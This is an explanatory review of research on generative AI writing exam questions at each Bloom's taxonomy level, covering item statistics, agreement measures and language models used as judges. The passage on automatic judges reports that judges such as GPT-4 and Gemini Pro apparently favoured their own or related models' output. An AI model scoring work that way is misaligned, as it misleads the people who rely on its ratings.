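# How well generative AI writes educational questions at each level of Bloom's taxonomy

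## What are Bloom's levels, and what is a generated question made of?

Bloom's taxonomy classifies what teachers expect students to do with what they learn, from recalling a fact to producing something new. Teachers and examiners use it to describe the kind of thinking a question demands. Many now draft questions with large language models, programs that generate text from written requests, and they usually word those requests in the taxonomy's terms, asking for two questions that test recall, for example, and one that calls for analysis. Researchers commonly report that the models write recall and comprehension questions well but have trouble with application and creation questions, though some studies suggest the opposite. It is hard to weigh these findings without knowing what the levels mean and what a question consists of.

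### The taxonomy and its revision

Benjamin Bloom, associate director of the Board of Examinations at the University of Chicago, started the taxonomy to save examiners work. He wanted faculty at different universities to share banks of test questions, each measuring a known objective. From 1949 a group of measurement specialists met about twice a year to work out the categories, and in 1956 they published a handbook with six: Knowledge, Comprehension, Application, Analysis, Synthesis and Evaluation. David Krathwohl, who co-wrote the handbook, recounts this history in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (2002). He reports that when people used the categories to sort existing objectives and tests, they almost always found a heavy emphasis on recall, so this emphasis predates AI-generated questions.

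A team under Lorin Anderson and Krathwohl published the revision in 2001. They turned the category names into verbs and swapped the top two, which gives the six levels in use today: Remember, Understand, Apply, Analyze, Evaluate and Create. They also added a second dimension. An objective such as "remember the law of supply and demand" has a verb, which says what the student does, and a noun, which says what the student does it to. The old Knowledge category had mixed the two. The revision sorts the nouns into four kinds of knowledge:

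- Factual knowledge covers terms and details, such as what the word "outlier" means.
- Conceptual knowledge covers how the pieces relate, such as why a lopsided set of numbers pulls the mean and the median apart.
- Procedural knowledge covers how to do something, such as finding the median of an even number of values.
- Metacognitive knowledge covers one's own thinking, such as knowing that one tends to reach for the mean out of habit.

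In practice, the taxonomy's two dimensions, knowledge type and cognitive process (the verb), overlap. *Probing Internal Assumptions of the Revised Bloom's Taxonomy* (Larsen, Endo, Yee and colleagues, 2022) classified 940 biology questions and found that factual knowledge went mostly with Remember and procedural knowledge with Apply, while conceptual knowledge went with the other four verbs. It also notes that researchers and instructors tend to use the verbs alone, and "Bloom's level" nearly always means the verb.

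Remember and Understand are the lower-order levels, and Analyze, Evaluate and Create are the higher-order ones. Papers disagree about Apply. *High-Order Question Generation in a Multilingual Educational Context* (2026) groups it with the lower levels, while *Using Assessments to Investigate and Compare the Nature of Learning*, an analysis of university science exams, groups it with the higher ones. This disagreement is a good reason to name Apply separately.

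### One topic at six levels

Suppose the five people at a small firm earn 30, 32, 34, 36 and 168 thousand dollars a year. The last salary is an outlier, a value far from the rest. The mean is 300 / 5 = 60. The median, the middle value when the numbers are in order, is 34. Without the outlier, the mean and median are both 33.

| Level | Question | What the student has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | What is the median of a set of numbers? | Retrieve a definition from memory. |
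| Understand | Why does the salary of 168 push the mean so far above the median? | Explain one relationship: the mean takes in the full size of every value, the median only their order. |
| Apply | Calculate the mean and the median of the five salaries. | Carry out two known procedures. |
| Analyze | The firm advertises average pay of 60. The union says typical pay is 34. How did each get its figure from the same list, and whom does each choice suit? | Take both claims apart, trace each to a statistic, and connect the statistic to a purpose. |
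| Evaluate | An applicant wants to know what she is likely to earn. Judge the firm's figure by how close it comes to what most staff earn and by whether it uses all the data. | Weigh a claim against criteria that pull in different directions, and defend a verdict. |
| Create | Devise a measure of typical pay that uses more of the data than the median but moves less than the mean when one salary changes. | Combine known ideas into something new to the student. |

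Some levels are hard to tell apart. Larsen and colleagues classify a question about a single relationship as Understand, and one about how several relationships fit into a whole as Analyze. Apply covers two kinds of task. The question in the table asks for a routine calculation, which the revised taxonomy calls executing. Implementing demands much more, because students must choose the procedure as well as carry it out. For example, they might be given a list of house prices they have never seen and asked for a sensible summary, without being told which statistic to use.

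The verb in a question doesn't reliably indicate its level. When Larsen and colleagues recorded the words that opened each question, the five most common ("which", "what", "how", "describe" and "explain") each appeared at five or more of the six levels. The level also depends on what the class has already covered. An exam question about a graph requires analysis, but if the instructor has handed out a study guide listing the accepted analyses, it requires memory. The Create question above can also be answered from memory, because an existing measure, the trimmed mean, fits its description. A student who learned last week that the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest (here, 34 again) can simply write it down. Neither a teacher nor a model can determine a question's level from its wording alone, and the model usually has less information about what the class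 has covered.

### How strict is the order?

Bloom's group assumed a cumulative hierarchy, in which a student had to master each category before the next. Critics have challenged this assumption more than any other, and most of the evidence supports them. Among the findings that Larsen and colleagues collect, one common factor predicted how students did in all six categories, and Comprehension had a direct link to Analysis that skipped Application, the category between them.

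A more recent result gives mixed support for the order. *Measuring cognitive levels in high-stakes testing* (2025) fitted a statistical model of skills to the answers of 1,000 applicants to English PhD programmes in Iran. Very few applicants appeared to have mastered Analyze alone, which the researchers took as a sign of hierarchy. But the model also put about 14 percent of applicants in a group that had mastered Understand and Analyze but not Remember, which a strict hierarchy rules out.

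The revisers had already given up the idea of a strict hierarchy. Krathwohl concedes that the levels overlap, and that explaining something (Understand) can be more complex than carrying out a routine (Apply). He claims only that the centre points of the six categories probably increase in complexity.

That is enough for people who use the taxonomy to plan. They draw a grid with the six processes across the top and the four kinds of knowledge down the side, enter a course's objectives, and look for gaps. Krathwohl's example is a unit on colonial American history with four objectives, only one of them at Remember. The rows for procedural and metacognitive knowledge are empty, which might prompt the teacher to add a lesson on how to edit one's own writing. Exam-setters can also use the levels to look for mismatches. The University of Saskatchewan's *Level of learning audit for exam questions*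 (2025) has the instructor identify the level of each learning outcome and then check that the questions on it are at the same level.

This reply seems right for planning, which needs categories that people can tell apart (whether judges do agree on them is an empirical matter) but does not need every Apply question to outrank every Understand question. Research on generated questions often does need the levels to be ordered, because it counts questions that landed "too low" or "too high". A slip from Analyze to Remember is meaningful on any reading of the taxonomy, but a slip from Apply to Understand may mean very little.

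### The parts of an item

Test writers call a single question, with everything that belongs to it, an item. An open question needs a model answer or a marking guide. A multiple-choice item has a stem (the question text), a key (the correct option) and distractors (the wrong options):

- Stem: What is the median of 30, 32, 34, 36 and 168?
- Key: 34
- Distractors: 60, 99, 138

Each distractor here corresponds to a particular mistake. A student might pick 60 by confusing the median with the mean, 99 by taking the halfway point between the lowest and highest salaries, or 138 by thinking of the range. In *Distractor Efficiency in an Item Pool for a Statistics Classroom Exam*, Testa, Toscano and Rosato (2018) treat functioning distractors, which tempt some students, as a key aspect of multiple-choice testing. If nobody would choose 138, the item has three options in practice.

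A small change in wording can ruin an item. If the stem uses "average" instead of "median", both 34 and 60 become defensible answers. Test writers call this kind of fault an item-writing flaw. The format also affects which level an item can test. A student answering a multiple-choice question picks from a list and produces nothing, so it is doubtful that the format can test Create at all.

Once students have sat the test, two numbers describe how an item performed. The difficulty index is the proportion of students who answered correctly:

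P = R / N

The difficulty index is P = R / N, where R is the number of correct answers and N is the number of students. If 64 of 100 students get the median item right, P = 64 / 100 = 0.64. Despite the index's name, a higher value means an easier item.

The discrimination index measures how much more often strong students than weak students answer correctly. The examiner ranks the students by their total score and compares equal groups from the top and the bottom:

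D = (U − L) / n

U and L are the numbers of correct answers in the upper and lower groups, and n is the size of one group. If 22 of the top 25 students and 12 of the bottom 25 get the item right, D = (22 − 12) / 25 = 0.40. D ranges from −1 to +1, and a negative value means that weak students did better on the item than strong ones, which often indicates a wrong answer key or an ambiguous stem. Some researchers instead report the point-biserial correlation between success on the item and the student's score on the test.

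Cut-offs for P and D vary. In *Comparative analysis of short answer questions and multiple-choice questions in formative assessment*, an item counts as easy when P exceeds 0.70, and a D of 0.35 or more counts as excellent. In *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine*, the acceptable range for P is 0.25 to 0.75, so an item with a P of 0.72 is easy by the first paper's cut-off but acceptable by the second's. Both indices also depend on who takes the test. The item about the median, for example, would have a P close to 1 among statistics graduates.

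### Level is not difficulty

A question at a higher level can be easier than one at a lower level. For example, nearly every student in a class will be able to find the median of 30, 32 and 34, which is an Apply question, but hardly any will know who first used the word "median" in English, which requires only recall.

Exam data mostly support this. *Using Assessments to Investigate and Compare the Nature of Learning* draws on a year of introductory biology and physics exams at one public university. Across about 900 biology questions, the correlation between a question's level and the share of students who got it right was −0.018, effectively zero. In physics, with under 300 questions, it was −0.169, a weak tendency for higher-level questions to be harder. Some physics questions at the application level were easy for most students. These data are too limited to show what happens at the top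 of the scale, because 93 percent of the biology questions were at the two lowest levels and neither course had any questions at Evaluation.

The Iranian study found a much stronger link, with level accounting for about 45 percent of the variation in difficulty. Recall questions were easier. But that exam section had only 30 questions at three levels, and the researchers adjusted their coding of the levels partly by how well it fitted the same applicants' answers, which may have strengthened the link.

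*A literature review of research on question generation in education* (Dong et al., 2025) describes difficulty and cognitive level as interrelated but independent, which fits this evidence. But one of its tables sorts Bloom's categories into "low", "middle" and "high" difficulty, which shows how easily the two ideas are confused. Asking a model to make a question harder is different from asking it to make the question higher-level, and the model can do one without the other.

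### Asking a model for questions

For most of the history of automatic question writing, a teacher could not make either request in plain words. Dong and colleagues divide that history into three stages. In the first, which began in the 1970s, programs used templates and grammar rules. For example, a rule could turn "The median is the middle value" into "What is the middle value?" by replacing "The median" with "What". The questions were often monotonous, and the programs could not handle anything the rule-writers had not foreseen.

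From 2017, neural networks became the main method. They learned from collections of passages paired with questions and answers, the best known of which is SQuAD. Dong and colleagues give an example in which a system received a passage on steam engines and the target answer "electric", and produced a question about the heating element in toy engines. A student could answer it by finding the word in the passage. Scaria, Chenna and Subramani (2024), in *Automated Educational Question Generation at Different Bloom's Skill Levels*, note that most earlier systems generally tested lower-order skills or asked for answers that the text stated directly. *From Answers to Questions* (2025) reports that the networks also handled complex instructions poorly, and *Leveraging In-Context Learning and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Automatic Question Generation* (2025) adds that they struggled with specialist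 subjects when training data were scarce.

To use a large language model, a teacher writes a prompt, which is an instruction in ordinary language, and doesn't have to retrain the model. A prompt must contain at least a topic. Scaria and colleagues gave five models from 2023, including GPT-4, no information about the content of a graduate data science course except the topic names, and relied on what the models had learned in training. Their prompts also asked for one question at each of Bloom's levels. The level named in a prompt is the target level.

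*Lightweight Prompt Engineering for Cognitive Alignment in Educational AI* (2025) compares a prompt that gives only the concept and the Bloom level with one that also describes the level and lists suitable action verbs. Because verbs match levels only loosely in real exams, a model given the verb list may begin a question with "analyze" even though answering it needs only recall.

Teachers can also supply a source text, such as a textbook chapter, and ask for questions about it. *High-Order Question Generation in a Multilingual Educational Context* adapts Scaria and colleagues' prompts in this way for the Analyze, Evaluate and Create levels. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a body of material for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt.

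Finally, the prompt can include sample questions for the model to imitate, which is called few-shot prompting. Scaria and colleagues wrote one sample for each level. They also tried chain-of-thought instructions, which tell the model to work through the task in steps before writing the question. *From Memorization to Creation* (2026) combines samples with two ways of setting the level. In one, the model identifies the relevant piece of knowledge and level before writing the question. In the other, the prompt specifies both, so the teacher chooses the level.

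## How are a question's level and quality measured, and do the judges agree?

A language model asked for a question at one level of Bloom's taxonomy may write one at another, so a judge has to read the finished question and decide what it requires of a student. Researchers usually use two or more teachers, a second language model, or both as judges. Every percentage reported in this field depends on their decisions, and the judges disagree more often than a reader would guess from the percentages.

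### Working down a rubric

Judges normally work from a rubric, a fixed list of things to check about each item. Scaria and colleagues used one with nine checks. Two lecturers who had taught data science to large graduate classes read 2,550 generated questions in random order. They knew the course topic behind each question but not the level that the prompt had asked for. For each question they answered, in this order:

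1. Can you understand what it asks?
2. Is it on topic, grammatical and clear?
3. If it is only more or less clear, can you reword it? Can students answer it with the information given?
4. Does it matter for the topic, and would you use it in your course?
5. Which of Bloom's six levels does it belong to?

If a lecturer cannot understand a question, finds it unclear or unanswerable, or would not use it in class, the assessment ends there and the question gets no Bloom level. If the lecturer finds the question more or less clear, they reword it and judge the reworded version.

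Other researchers use shorter lists on the same principle. In *High-Order Question Generation in a Multilingual Educational Context*, secondary teachers who marked a question as unanswerable skipped the remaining ratings, including its level. *From Memorization to Creation* assigns levels only to questions that are readable, answerable and clearly different from the sample question given to the model.

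This order makes sense, since a garbled question has no clear level and experts' time is expensive. But it means that level match, the share of generated questions that judges place at the target level, usually leaves out questions that failed an earlier check. In the data science study, 78 percent of questions passed and 65.56 percent of those matched their target, so 51 percent of all questions (0.78 × 0.6556) were both usable and on target. A teacher who wants to know how many of ten generated questions will be worth keeping needs the 51 percent figure, but studies tend to emphasize figures like the 66 percent.

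The filter can also hide poor results at particular levels. Suppose a model writes ten Remember questions and ten Create questions. All ten Remember questions pass the checks and nine match their intended level, but only four Create questions pass and two match. Level match is 79 percent (11 of 14) over the questions that passed and 55 percent (11 of 20) over all the questions. For Create alone, the figures are 50 and 20 percent. Something like this probably happened in the data science study, because Scaria and colleagues report that most of their models could not write high-quality Create questions.

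One of their rules can lower the level-match figure instead. A question counted as a match only if both lecturers chose the target level, so using only one of them as judge would give the same figure or a higher one for the same questions. To compare level-match figures, a reader needs to know which questions each study excluded and how many judges had to choose the target level.

### Four scores for the same questions

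Level match treats every miss alike, so several researchers also measure how far off a question landed. They number the levels from 1 (Remember) to 6 (Create). If T is a question's target level, J the level that the judge gives it, and N the number of questions, then:

- Level match = (number of questions where J = T) / N
- Mean signed shift = sum of (J − T) / N
- Mean absolute shift = sum of |J − T| / N
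- Target-zone accuracy = (number of questions where J falls in the same zone as T) / N, a zone being a group of neighbouring levels

Here are four questions with their targets and the judge's verdicts.

| Question | Target | Judged | Signed shift | Absolute shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (Remember) | 1 (Remember) | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 (Apply) | 2 (Understand) | −1 | 1 |
| C | 4 (Analyze) | 6 (Create) | +2 | 2 |
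| D | 6 (Create) | 3 (Apply) | −3 | 3 |

Only question A matches, so level match is 1 / 4 = 25 percent. The mean signed shift is (0 − 1 + 2 − 3) / 4 = −0.5, and the mean absolute shift is (0 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 4 = 1.5. The three misses average two levels each. The signed mean alone understates these errors, at only half a level low, because the upward miss on question C cancels part of the downward misses on B and D.

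Target-zone accuracy depends on where the zones begin and end. If the three zones are lower-order, Apply and higher-order, A and C are in the right zone and accuracy is 50 percent. If Apply joins the lower-order levels, B also counts and accuracy rises to 75 percent. If Apply joins the higher-order levels instead, accuracy is also 75 percent, but the third question counted is D, which missed its target by three levels.

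Zhang and Rayz (2026), in *From Execution to Education*, avoid that problem by leaving out the middle levels. When they ask a model for a lower-level version of a programming task, they accept Remember or Understand, and when they ask for a higher-level version, they accept Evaluate or Create. They calculate signed shift by subtracting the original task's level from the rewritten task's level, so a positive number is a success if the prompt asked for a higher level and a failure if it asked for a lower one. The shifts in the table above are relative to the target level instead, so zero is ideal.

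The shift scores have two further weaknesses. They treat the six levels as evenly spaced, although even the order of the levels is only approximate. They also allow errors in only one direction at the ends of the scale, because a judge cannot place a Remember question below its target or a Create question above it. A judge who picked levels at random would give an average verdict of 3.5, a mean shift of +2.5 for Remember targets and −2.5 for Create targets. Careless judging alone can therefore make a model's Remember questions seem too high on the scale and its Create questions too low. The same random judge would give a level match of about 17 percent and would place questions in a given two-level zone a third of the time.

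*From Memorization to Creation* sorts misses into three kinds: drifts of one level, upward leaps of two or more, and downward regressions of two or more. It reports each kind as a share of the misses. Questions B, C and D are one of each, so each kind makes up 33 percent of the misses but only 25 percent of the questions. The gap between the two figures is much wider for a model that rarely misses.

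### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges who label at random will still agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of questions on which the judges agree, and Pe is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

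Suppose two teachers sort 100 questions into answerable and unanswerable. They both call 82 answerable and 2 unanswerable, and they split on the other 16, eight each way, so they agree on 84 percent. But each teacher calls 90 of the 100 questions answerable, so they would agree on 82 percent by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11, which looks very poor.

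Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. When nearly all the items fall in one category, kappa can be tiny even though the judges rarely disagree. This happened with the secondary teachers in *High-Order Question Generation in a Multilingual Educational Context*, who agreed on answerability 74.4 percent of the time but had a kappa of 0.109. Researchers often switch to Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement, Pe, differently. For two categories, Pe = 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of "answerable" verdicts. In the example, Pe is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and AC1 is (0.84 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.80. The secondary teachers' AC1 was 0.643.

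In the example, the teachers agreed on only two of the 18 questions that at least one of them rated "unanswerable". For catching bad questions, 0.11 is therefore closer to the truth, though 0.80 is fair for describing a set of mostly sound ones.

Bloom's levels are ordered, so a disagreement between Remember and Create is worse than one between Remember and Understand. Weighted kappa therefore penalizes each disagreement according to the distance between the two levels. *Human-in-the-Loop Benchmarking of Heterogeneous LLMs for Automated Competency Assessment* (2026) uses the common quadratic version, in which the penalty is the squared distance, so ratings one level apart get a penalty of 1, three levels apart 9, and five levels apart 25. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average penalty to the average penalty expected by chance.

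Quadratically weighted kappa penalizes near misses very lightly. If one lecturer rates six questions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and another rates them 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, they never agree, and plain kappa is −0.2. But each pair of ratings differs by only one level, so the average squared difference is 1, against 5.83 expected by chance, and weighted kappa is 1 − 1 / 5.83 = 0.83. Weighted kappa is therefore always best read alongside the raw agreement.

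*PolicyLLM* (2026), a benchmark of questions about public policy, treats the levels as unordered labels and reports an unweighted kappa above 0.80. Other studies use Krippendorff's alpha, which handles any number of judges. The review *On the reliability of applying educational taxonomies* finds that researchers vary greatly in which statistics they choose and how they interpret them, and that many papers do not fully explain their method. A kappa of 0.8 reported without the method can therefore represent quite different amounts of agreement.

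### How far do people agree?

The two data science lecturers agreed closely. They chose the same level for 82 percent of the questions from the simplest prompt and at least 88 percent of those from the richer prompts, with weighted kappas of at least 0.83. The secondary teachers in *High-Order Question Generation in a Multilingual Educational Context* agreed less closely. Three of them divided 300 physics questions among themselves, and a fourth independently judged 90 of these. The fourth teacher chose the same level as the first three 36.5 percent of the time. Their weighted kappa was 0.38, and Gwet's AC2, a coefficient for ordered categories, was 0.266.

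Several things may explain the gap. The lecturers' questions came from prompts for all six levels, so some were easy to tell apart, such as a request for a definition and a request for a new design. The prompts in the physics study all aimed at higher-order thinking, which leaves more borderline cases. The lecturers had also already discarded questions they would not use, whereas the teachers had dropped only the unanswerable ones. Both lecturers taught the same subject to the same kind of student, while the four teachers had between two and more than ten years' experience and were judging questions in Basque, Spanish and English. The physics researchers point to differences in background, teaching style and classroom needs. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

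Other studies suggest that people who label questions for a research project agree more closely than teachers who are simply given questions to label. In Testa and colleagues, two authors sorted statistics items into three levels with a kappa of 0.67. Two raters in *The retention benefits of cumulative versus non-cumulative midterms in introductory biology* reached 88 percent agreement on level, with a kappa of 0.81. *Evaluating cognitive depth of AI-generated multiple-choice questions with Bloom’s Taxonomy* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports weighted kappas of 0.74 to 0.86 between two investigators who judged 300 generated dental items. However, they rated on a five-point scale how well each item fitted each level, which is easier than choosing a level.

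By contrast, Karpen and Welch (2016), in *Assessing the Inter-Rater Reliability and Accuracy of Pharmacy Faculty's Bloom's Taxonomy Classifications*, asked pharmacy faculty to classify six example exam questions. Their inter-rater reliability was 0.25, and they chose the correct level 46 percent of the time. Six questions is a small sample, but a teacher with a batch of generated questions is in much the same position.

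Accuracy in the pharmacy study rose to 81.8 percent when Karpen and Welch merged the six levels into three: Knowledge, Comprehension with Application, and Analysis with Synthesis and Evaluation. Some of that rise occurred simply because fewer categories leave less room for error. Merging levels can also lower agreement. The biology raters got a lower kappa (0.71) when they divided questions into lower-order and higher-order than when they assigned Bloom's levels, because the dividing line ran through Apply. They disagreed over Apply questions in particular, and settled on a rule that an Apply question is higher-order if it takes two or more cognitive steps, unless a memorised routine can replace the second.

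Disagreement on this scale limits what a level-match figure can show about a model. If two teachers choose the same level for 36.5 percent of questions, no model can match both teachers' choices on more than that share. The model would seem to fail on most of the rest because the teachers disagree with each other.

Agreement on quality also varies. The two lecturers agreed perfectly on grammar, but their kappa fell as low as 0.58 on whether they would use a question. The secondary teachers' kappa was 0.231 when asked something similar. In *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions*, four experts rated 24 exam questions and showed little agreement. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.18 for whether a question suited undergraduate exams and 0.07 for its teaching quality.

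Counts of item-writing flaws can depend on who does the coding, even though flaws are faults of construction and ought to be more objective. *Associations between item characteristics and statistical performance* examined 173 paediatric exam items and found a flaw in 16 percent of them, but a single trainee among the coders identified 93 percent of all the flaws. Without that trainee, the rate might have been a few percent. A low flaw rate can therefore mean that nobody on the panel was good at finding flaws.

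### Language models as judges

Experts need a long time to label thousands of questions, so many researchers use an automatic judge, a language model that rates or classifies questions in place of a person. An early large example is the benchmark by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr.Academy*. They gave eleven models of the time, among them GPT-4 and Claude 2, thousands of passages and asked for questions at each of the six levels. GPT-4 then scored every question three times, and two positive scores out of three earned the point. There were four metrics:

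- Consistency: does the question fit the taxonomy?
- Relevance: is it mostly about the passage?
- Coverage: do all the questions on a passage together address more than half of it?
- Representativeness: does the question capture more than half of the important content?

The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest because its models are old and its scores do not measure what a teacher would assume. The printed scoring rule for consistency gives the point to a question that fits any one of the six levels, so a recall question passes even if the prompt asked for Create. The paper's main text describes a stricter test. Under the printed rule, GPT-4's 98.5 percent for consistency on general passages does not show how often its questions matched the requested level.

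Chen and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.947 between GPT-4's scores and those of human raters. They calculated it from the average scores of eleven models, which ranged from very weak to strong. On consistency, the human raters gave BLOOM-7B 30.8 and GPT-4 83.8. Almost any sensible scorer would rank such models in roughly the right order but could still misjudge many individual questions. GPT-4 was also one of the models being judged, and it wrote half the passages. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that judges recognise and favour their own output. Chen and colleagues defend their use of GPT-4 on the grounds that it did not know who had written which question and that a weak model would lose under any judge. This is convincing for the large gaps but not for the three points between GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the overall ranking.

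Scaria and colleagues tested Gemini Pro, a Google model, as an automatic judge, giving it the same rubric as the two lecturers. It put most of the questions at Apply or Analyze. The prompts had asked for all six levels equally often, so a judge that used only those two could match the requested level for little more than a third of the questions. For GPT-4's questions from the simplest prompt, the lecturers judged that 74 percent matched the requested level, while Gemini Pro judged that 38 percent did. Gemini Pro also ranked Google's own Palm 2 higher than the lecturers did, and the researchers suspect that the two models shared training data or methods. They advise extreme caution with automatic judges.

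Later judges have done better on some checks than on others. *From Memorization to Creation* takes a majority vote of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini) and discards cases where they disagree too much. On social-science questions, the vote matched human experts 98.08 percent of the time on readability and 95.83 percent on answerability, but only 46.58 percent on level. The first two figures overstate the judge's ability, because it rated nearly every question readable and answerable, and giving every question those ratings would have scored almost as well. Agreement on level ranged from 25 percent to 75 percent depending on which model had written the questions, so the vote cannot fairly compare those models on level.

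Zhang and Rayz, by contrast, report near-perfect agreement. Their judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024), reached a Gwet's AC2 of 0.95 against expert consensus on 150 programming tasks. The tasks come from a companion study, *Do Programmers and AI See the Same Problem?* (2026), in which the experts put most of them at Apply or Analyze. If the experts had put half the tasks at each of those two levels, a judge that answered "Apply" every time would be wrong about half of them but still get an AC2 of about 0.97, because quadratic weights barely penalize a one-level error. The real judge was surely better than that, but an AC2 of 0.95 on such a narrow range of levels doesn't prove it.

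The companion study also found that several of the five models it tested overused the Create level. Zhang and Rayz use the judge to compare conditions and do not treat each label as definitive, because the rewritten tasks may differ from the tasks on which they checked the judge.

The best evidence on stronger judges comes from *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification* (Faraji, Molavi and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5, a 2025 model, labeled 4,179 questions from five collections. The paper compared these labels with the existing ones using weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1. For each level, the score combines the share of questions the judge put there that belong there with the share of questions belonging there that the judge found. It then averages across levels, giving more weight to levels with more questions. GPT-5 scored between 0.71 and 0.76 with no examples in the prompt, and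 between 0.76 and 0.84 with up to ten well-chosen examples per level and a list of verbs typical of the course.

One of the five collections consists of 1,838 of the generated data science questions. On these, GPT-5 reached 0.75 without examples and 0.82 with them, which is close to the lecturers' agreement with each other and much better than Gemini Pro. However, the models labelled every question in each collection, apparently including those used as examples. In the smallest collection, up to 60 of the 126 questions could be examples, so its score is probably inflated. In the data science collection the effect can only be slight.

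Faraji and colleagues also trained conventional classifiers on one collection and tested them on the others. The BERT model, trained on four fifths of a collection of 1,200 exam questions, scored 0.91 on the remaining fifth but only 0.52 to 0.68 on the other four collections. On average the scores fell by 0.28. BERT had apparently learned how one group of teachers labels questions. A better judge cannot remove this problem, because the collections were labeled with different ideas of what the levels mean.

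It seems reasonable to compare an automated judge with people on the same questions, but *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that the usual comparison favors the judge. Researchers often measure the judge's agreement with a pooled label, such as the median of several raters, and set this beside the agreement between individual raters. A pooled label is steadier than any one person's, so it is easier to match. A fairer method is to compare the judge's average agreement with each person to people's average agreement with each other. If the two are about equal, the judge is as good as an extra teacher, which in the physics study would have meant matching a colleague about a third of the time.

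Agreement among several automatic judges is weaker evidence. In *How Do I ...?* (2026), eleven models sorted students' questions to a chatbot by type. Kappa was 0.532 among the models and 0.472 among three human experts on the same questions, and adding the experts to the pool lowered the overall kappa. Models may agree because they share biases. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites two relevant studies. In one, two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. In the other, a panel of small judges from different model families matched human ratings better than one large judge did. A vote among three models from one company offers less protection against shared biases.

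### Verbs as evidence of level

The easiest way to label a question's level is to look up its verb in a list. *From Memorization to Creation* used a verb list to assign levels to about 1,400 computer science questions, and these levels became the targets for the questions that the models generated. When a generated question did not match its target, the error could have come from the model, the judge or the verb list.

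Published lists of Bloom's verbs disagree, which is good reason to doubt them. *A Pragmatic Master List of Action Verbs for Bloom's Taxonomy* (2020) compared 47 lists from British universities, textbooks and a professional body. They contained 401 different verbs, four of which ("select", "explain", "relate" and "arrange") each appeared at all six levels across the lists. Of the verbs that appeared at only one level, the most consistent was "list", which 43 of the 47 lists put under Knowledge. More than half of the lists cited no source.

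The researchers built a majority version of the lists, keeping verbs that appeared in more than half of them and mostly at one level. Even this version puts "calculate" under Analysis, so "Calculate the mean and the median of the five salaries" would count as an Analyze question rather than an Apply one.

Verbs do carry some information. Faraji and colleagues found that adding verbs that experts had picked for each collection raised GPT-5's score from 0.79 to 0.84 on one collection and from 0.80 to 0.83 on another, but made no difference on the generated data science questions. Such a list helps because, unlike a general list from the internet, it records the habits of a particular set of teachers.

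When the prompt, the judge and the targets all rely on verbs, the judge will find the verbs that the prompt recommended and report a high level match, whether or not the student has to analyse anything.

### The same question, different students

All these procedures assume that a question has a level and that a good enough judge could identify it from the text. Stringer, Santen and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Bloom's Taxonomy in Multiple Choice Questions*, compared the intended level of questions with the level students perceived. Three clinicians and three educators agreed that ten practice questions on endocrinology were lower-order and ten were higher-order, counting Apply as higher-order. Then 137 first-year medical students took the test. After each answer, they said whether they thought the question was higher-order or lower-order, and how confident they were.

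On average the students agreed with the faculty 70.2 percent of the time, where guessing would give about 50 percent. Students who got a question wrong were more likely to call it higher-order, whatever the faculty had intended. On questions that the faculty had labelled higher-order, the odds that a student agreed with the label were 3.8 times as high after a wrong answer as after a right one. On lower-order questions, the odds of agreement were 0.39 times as high after a wrong answer. The faculty had labelled Question 8 higher-order, but only 1.5 percent of students got it wrong, and 81 percent called it lower-order.

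Less confident students also tended to call questions higher-order. The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper's text and table give different odds ratios for the least confident students. The text gives 5.49, but the table gives 7.8 and lists 5.49 for the second most confident group. Students' total scores had no significant link with how many questions they called higher-order.

Stringer and colleagues think students who know the material recognise a familiar pattern and answer from it, so a question meant to require analysis requires only recall from them. This explanation fits question 8. But the students labelled each question just after answering it, and those who struggled may have called it higher-order simply because it felt hard. The study could not observe students' thinking directly. It also covered only one class at one medical school and gave them only two labels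 to choose from.

*A Pragmatic Master List of Action Verbs for Bloom's Taxonomy* quotes a passage from the 1956 handbook in which Bloom's group made the same point. In it, two students solve the same algebra problem, one from memory and the other by reasoning from general principles.

When a judge assigns a level, the judge is predicting how an imagined student would answer. The two data science lecturers probably imagined much the same student, which may be why they agreed so well. Testa and colleagues accounted for this in their coding, where repeating an example that students had already seen counted as Knowledge. A judge has to know the course to apply such a rule. The lecturers who rated the data science questions had only the topic and their own teaching experience to go on, and an automatic judge with the same rubric doesn't have that experience.

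Researchers could reduce the problem by telling the judge what the class has covered. Faraji and colleagues have built a tool that gives the judge some information about the course. An instructor supplies sample questions for each level from their own course, the tool extracts the typical verbs, and a language model labels new questions by comparison. The model can learn from the samples how the instructor uses the six labels, but not whether an earlier handout contained the answer to a question.

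## What do models write when nobody specifies a level?

Teachers who draft material with a chatbot often don't specify what kind of thinking they want from students. Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025), in *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, asked ten history teachers what they would type to get a lesson plan. Most wrote a broad request with little more than a topic and a grade, and only two said they would send a second prompt to revise the result. The mix of Bloom levels in the questions a model writes from such requests is its default. The fullest evidence on this default comes from two examinations in the health professions.

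### The Hong Kong examination

Doctors who want to train as emergency specialists in Hong Kong must first pass an exam of 100 multiple-choice questions on anatomy, pathology, pharmacology and physiology. *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* (Law, So and colleagues, 2025) compared the August 2024 exam, which 26 subject experts wrote, with 100 questions from ChatGPT-4o. ChatGPT received the same sample questions and writing guides as the experts, and its prompt did not ask for higher-order questions.

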